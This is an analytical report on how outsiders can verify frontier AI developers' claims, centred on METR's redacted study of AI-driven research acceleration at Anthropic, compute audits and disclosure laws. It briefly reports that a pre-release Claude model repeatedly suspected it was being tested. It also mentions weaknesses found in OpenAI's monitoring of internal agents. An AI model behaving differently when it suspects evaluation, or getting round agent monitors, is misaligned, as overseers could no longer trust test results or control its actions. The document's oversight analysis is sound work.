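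The consequences could be worse for international agreements. backslashN fears that Kaplan's disclosure undermines proposals in which inspectors would watch every cluster of chips large enough to train a dangerous model. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips take about four months to do 10²⁶ operations. If better algorithms cut the requirement to 10²⁵, 2,500 chips could finish in the same time, and a government could hide those far more easily. Nesov points out that how serious this is depends on which abilities are dangerous and how much compute they need.

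Kaplan's figure is a company's statement about its own models, and a low figure can keep a model below a legal threshold. Outsiders have learned that their estimates were wrong, but they still can't verify the corrected figure.

### Testing before release

Governments and contractors can test some models before the public gets them. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 lets developers give federal agencies access for up to 30 days before a broad release. According to The Next Web, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks to decide which models the process covers. The public sees neither the tests nor the results. It learned about the review of Astra from Brockman, who said that the government had not reported anything OpenAI needed to change. He may have been right, but outsiders couldn't check the company's summary against the review itself.

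Britain's AI Security Institute publishes some of its findings, including that a pre-release Claude model repeatedly suspected it was being tested. Developers also choose private evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. A developer that chooses the evaluator, the model version and the delivery date has considerable influence over the result, even if it never sees the questions.

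With more time, evaluators can catch rarer behavior. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. But testing a model before its release, however long it lasts, won't show how fast the developer is progressing or whether it has a stronger model that it doesn't plan to sell. Evaluators need the company's internal records to learn that.

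METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show that such records can reveal errors that readers of the published reports can't see. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. It found that Anthropic had based part of the argument on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Readers of the published report couldn't have caught the miscount because they saw only a summary of the survey. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because its own tests supported it, as did the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

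### METR's study of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a larger study, which METR began in August 2026, of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people were at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analyzing the data.

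Mowshowitz quotes METR as calling this access unprecedented. It included forecasts for a future model and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR was therefore better placed to judge what Anthropic's data implied than whether the data were right.

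The part of the analysis that METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. Unreleased models have no release date, so METR used the day most employees got access.

| What METR estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Growth in index scores since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
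| The same, under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment, including evidence it couldn't publish | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |

The main result means that Anthropic made nearly two years' progress, at its earlier rate, in one year. The 95 percent interval understates the total uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of test questions is distributed, and that assumption can stretch or shrink the top of the scale, where the newest models are. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

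The 1.4 for all developers is harder to interpret. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier figures were too low, part of the acceleration isn't real.

The result also depends on the baseline. METR compared the new pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which included a fairly slow stretch for Anthropic. Anthropic's safety threshold uses the fastest pace the company had sustained before AI contributed much. If the index rose by 10 points a year on average in the earlier period, by 12 in its best sustained stretch, and by 19 now, the new pace would be 1.9 times the average but only about 1.6 times the best stretch. A company could therefore nearly double its old average and still be well short of the threshold.

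METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and a gradable result. The team wasn't unanimous, and it was unsure how far the gains carry over to open-ended work. AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting the restriction to well-specified tasks.

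### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It thought factors besides AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. METR guessed that by October 2026, AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup. If the pace had doubled, factors besides AI would have raised it by only about a fifth. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share.

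The interviews suggest how AI had this effect. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. But here AI was helping humans do research. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, although researchers described early "signs of life".

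In informal Slack polls, employees voting with emoji said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that this need not contradict a doubling of overall progress. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the study or see the redacted material.

Cotra's argument begins with the fact that capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms. Suppose algorithms normally supply 60 percent of progress and compute 40 percent. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve 2.7 times as fast to double the total, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 2.7 is about 2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labor and experimental compute matter equally, progress on algorithms is proportional to

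√(labor × experimental compute)

Making progress two to three times as fast with the same computing power takes four to nine times as much labor. The easiest ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times.

That is close to the 12 in the staff polls and far below the fortyfold gain that Anthropic had estimated for a doubling. The agreement with the polls is weak evidence at best, because Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain and employees may be poor judges of their own speed. Still, the estimate shows that each researcher can gain a lot while the company gains much less.

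### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed material. It included a table of evidence it had seen but couldn't discuss, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Some cuts were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

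The evidence readers can check supports anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, so for a more definite answer they have to trust METR. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure about it, so another competent group could have reached a different figure from the same data.

There are reasons to trust METR's judgment. Mowshowitz notes that its team hadn't expected much acceleration, so its findings probably don't just reflect its expectations. METR also disclosed that one team member had discussed a role at Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the member's work. But METR depends on developers for access, and it acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect whether companies give it access again.

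Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic had published its own breakdown in September, and outsiders still have to take it on trust.

What outsiders learn through access describes one period and can quickly go out of date. In a three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitored the company's internal agents in July. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR hasn't verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

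### Evaluators on site and audited logs

Longer stays would help with that. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. Six of them have company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organizations, who would see what its own risk teams see, report incidents, and track figures such as the share of research that AI leads.

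Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess and should have expertise in how tests go wrong. These conditions are sensible, and clearer than anything OpenAI published about the expert panel that was to verify AGI under its Microsoft contract. But Anthropic still chooses the evaluators and can still require redactions. Giving several organizations the same access would help mainly because they could disagree. If three teams separately concluded that progress had doubled, readers would have less need to see the data.

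Dean and Larsen propose a routine way to check how much of a developer's computing power goes to making models more capable. The developer would log every job that runs on its chips, with the hours used, the person responsible and, for research, the code and data. It would then use AI and human reviewers to classify each job by whether it helps to make models more capable. About every two weeks it would publish the totals, and an outside auditor would verify them. The developer would also describe about 30 projects classified as not improving capabilities, drawn at random in proportion to their computing power.

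If a tenth of the computing power in that category really went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one mislabeled project. If the true share were 2 percent, the chance would fall to 45 percent. The auditor would also have to recognize the project from its description, which may be harder. Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define capabilities research crisply and that many cases are borderline.

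Dean and Larsen also think the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They worry most about developers using outside computing power without logging it and about mislabeled research, either of which could happen without anyone telling an outright lie. Executives might also deceive the auditor, or employees might deceive the executives. With additional measures, Dean and Larsen think the error could be limited to about 6 percent. If that means six percentage points of all computing power, a company that reported using 20 percent for capabilities might be using 26 percent, or nearly a third more.

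An audited log could settle the argument about how much compute went into a Claude model. It would be less useful for measuring progress toward AGI, because a company with better algorithms can build a much more capable model with the same compute.

### What the law lets authorities see

Governments have begun to require some disclosure, although none of the main laws uses AGI as a trigger.

| Rule | What authorities can see | What brings a model under it |
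|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks, incident reports, and companies' summaries of risks from internal use | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety frameworks and incident reports | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| EU AI Act | Technical documents and, in some cases, the model itself | General-purpose ability, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ operations |
| US executive order of June 2026 | The model, for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | Classified benchmarks |

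California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and issue a report with each new frontier model. Its most useful provision for outsiders makes these developers regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Officials therefore learn something about unreleased models, but the company writes the summary and the law gives officials no right to test the models.

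The law also lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction, justify it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. METR and Anthropic agreed on a somewhat similar arrangement.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for those that pose no imminent danger to life. New York is also creating an office to oversee developers.

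The EU has the strongest powers to inspect models directly. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model if a company's documents don't show whether it complies, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model through a programming interface or to its source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026, but The Next Web points out that they apply only once a model is on the market. The Commission therefore mostly can't use them to inspect Anthropic's and OpenAI's strongest unreleased models.

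The Act's closest term to AGI is "general-purpose", which covers models that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. Ordinary chatbots already meet that standard. A developer's duties don't change when it claims or denies having AGI. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a claim to have reached AGI isn't necessarily a claim about risk.

Securities law may apply more directly to such claims, because investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. The week METR published its study, Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-driven acceleration, according to Cotra, who thinks the company had already crossed it. The wording is cautious, but it tied Anthropic to a defined threshold in a document with legal consequences, which no developer has done with the word AGI.

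### What the secrecy protects

Some secrecy is easy to justify. A detailed account of a model's hacking skills could help criminals, and the estimates of algorithmic progress that Anthropic removed from METR's report could plausibly help its competitors. McCandlish made the argument about competitors in a post that Brinsa describes, but conceded that METR's work would be harder for outsiders to check.

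Secrecy can also protect a claim from scrutiny, and Anthropic's August risk report contains a possible example. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private data, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

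Trade secrecy doesn't explain why the public report left out the words "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor", because they wouldn't help a competitor train a better model. The difference mattered because the threshold was a doubling. But Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so "not yet" was a fair statement of its best guess. It also let METR publish the comparison, although it had the right to remove it. The public answer looks more like a simplification than an attempt to deceive, though the simplification happened to favor the company.

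A better test of the two explanations is whether a developer will show the information to someone who will keep it confidential. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for either METR's unredacted report or a justification of each redaction, according to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026). On 4 December, Anthropic refused to hand over the report. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, repeated the reason about other developers and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

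The same day, Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that Anthropic might have grounds not to publish the material, but argued that it could still show it to a parliamentary committee. Competitors would learn nothing from a confidential copy unless it leaked. Anthropic might reasonably fear a leak, or fear that other legislatures would make the same demand, but it could reduce the risk of a leak by letting members read the report in a closed room. If it refused even that, protecting trade secrets would be a much less convincing reason for withholding the report.
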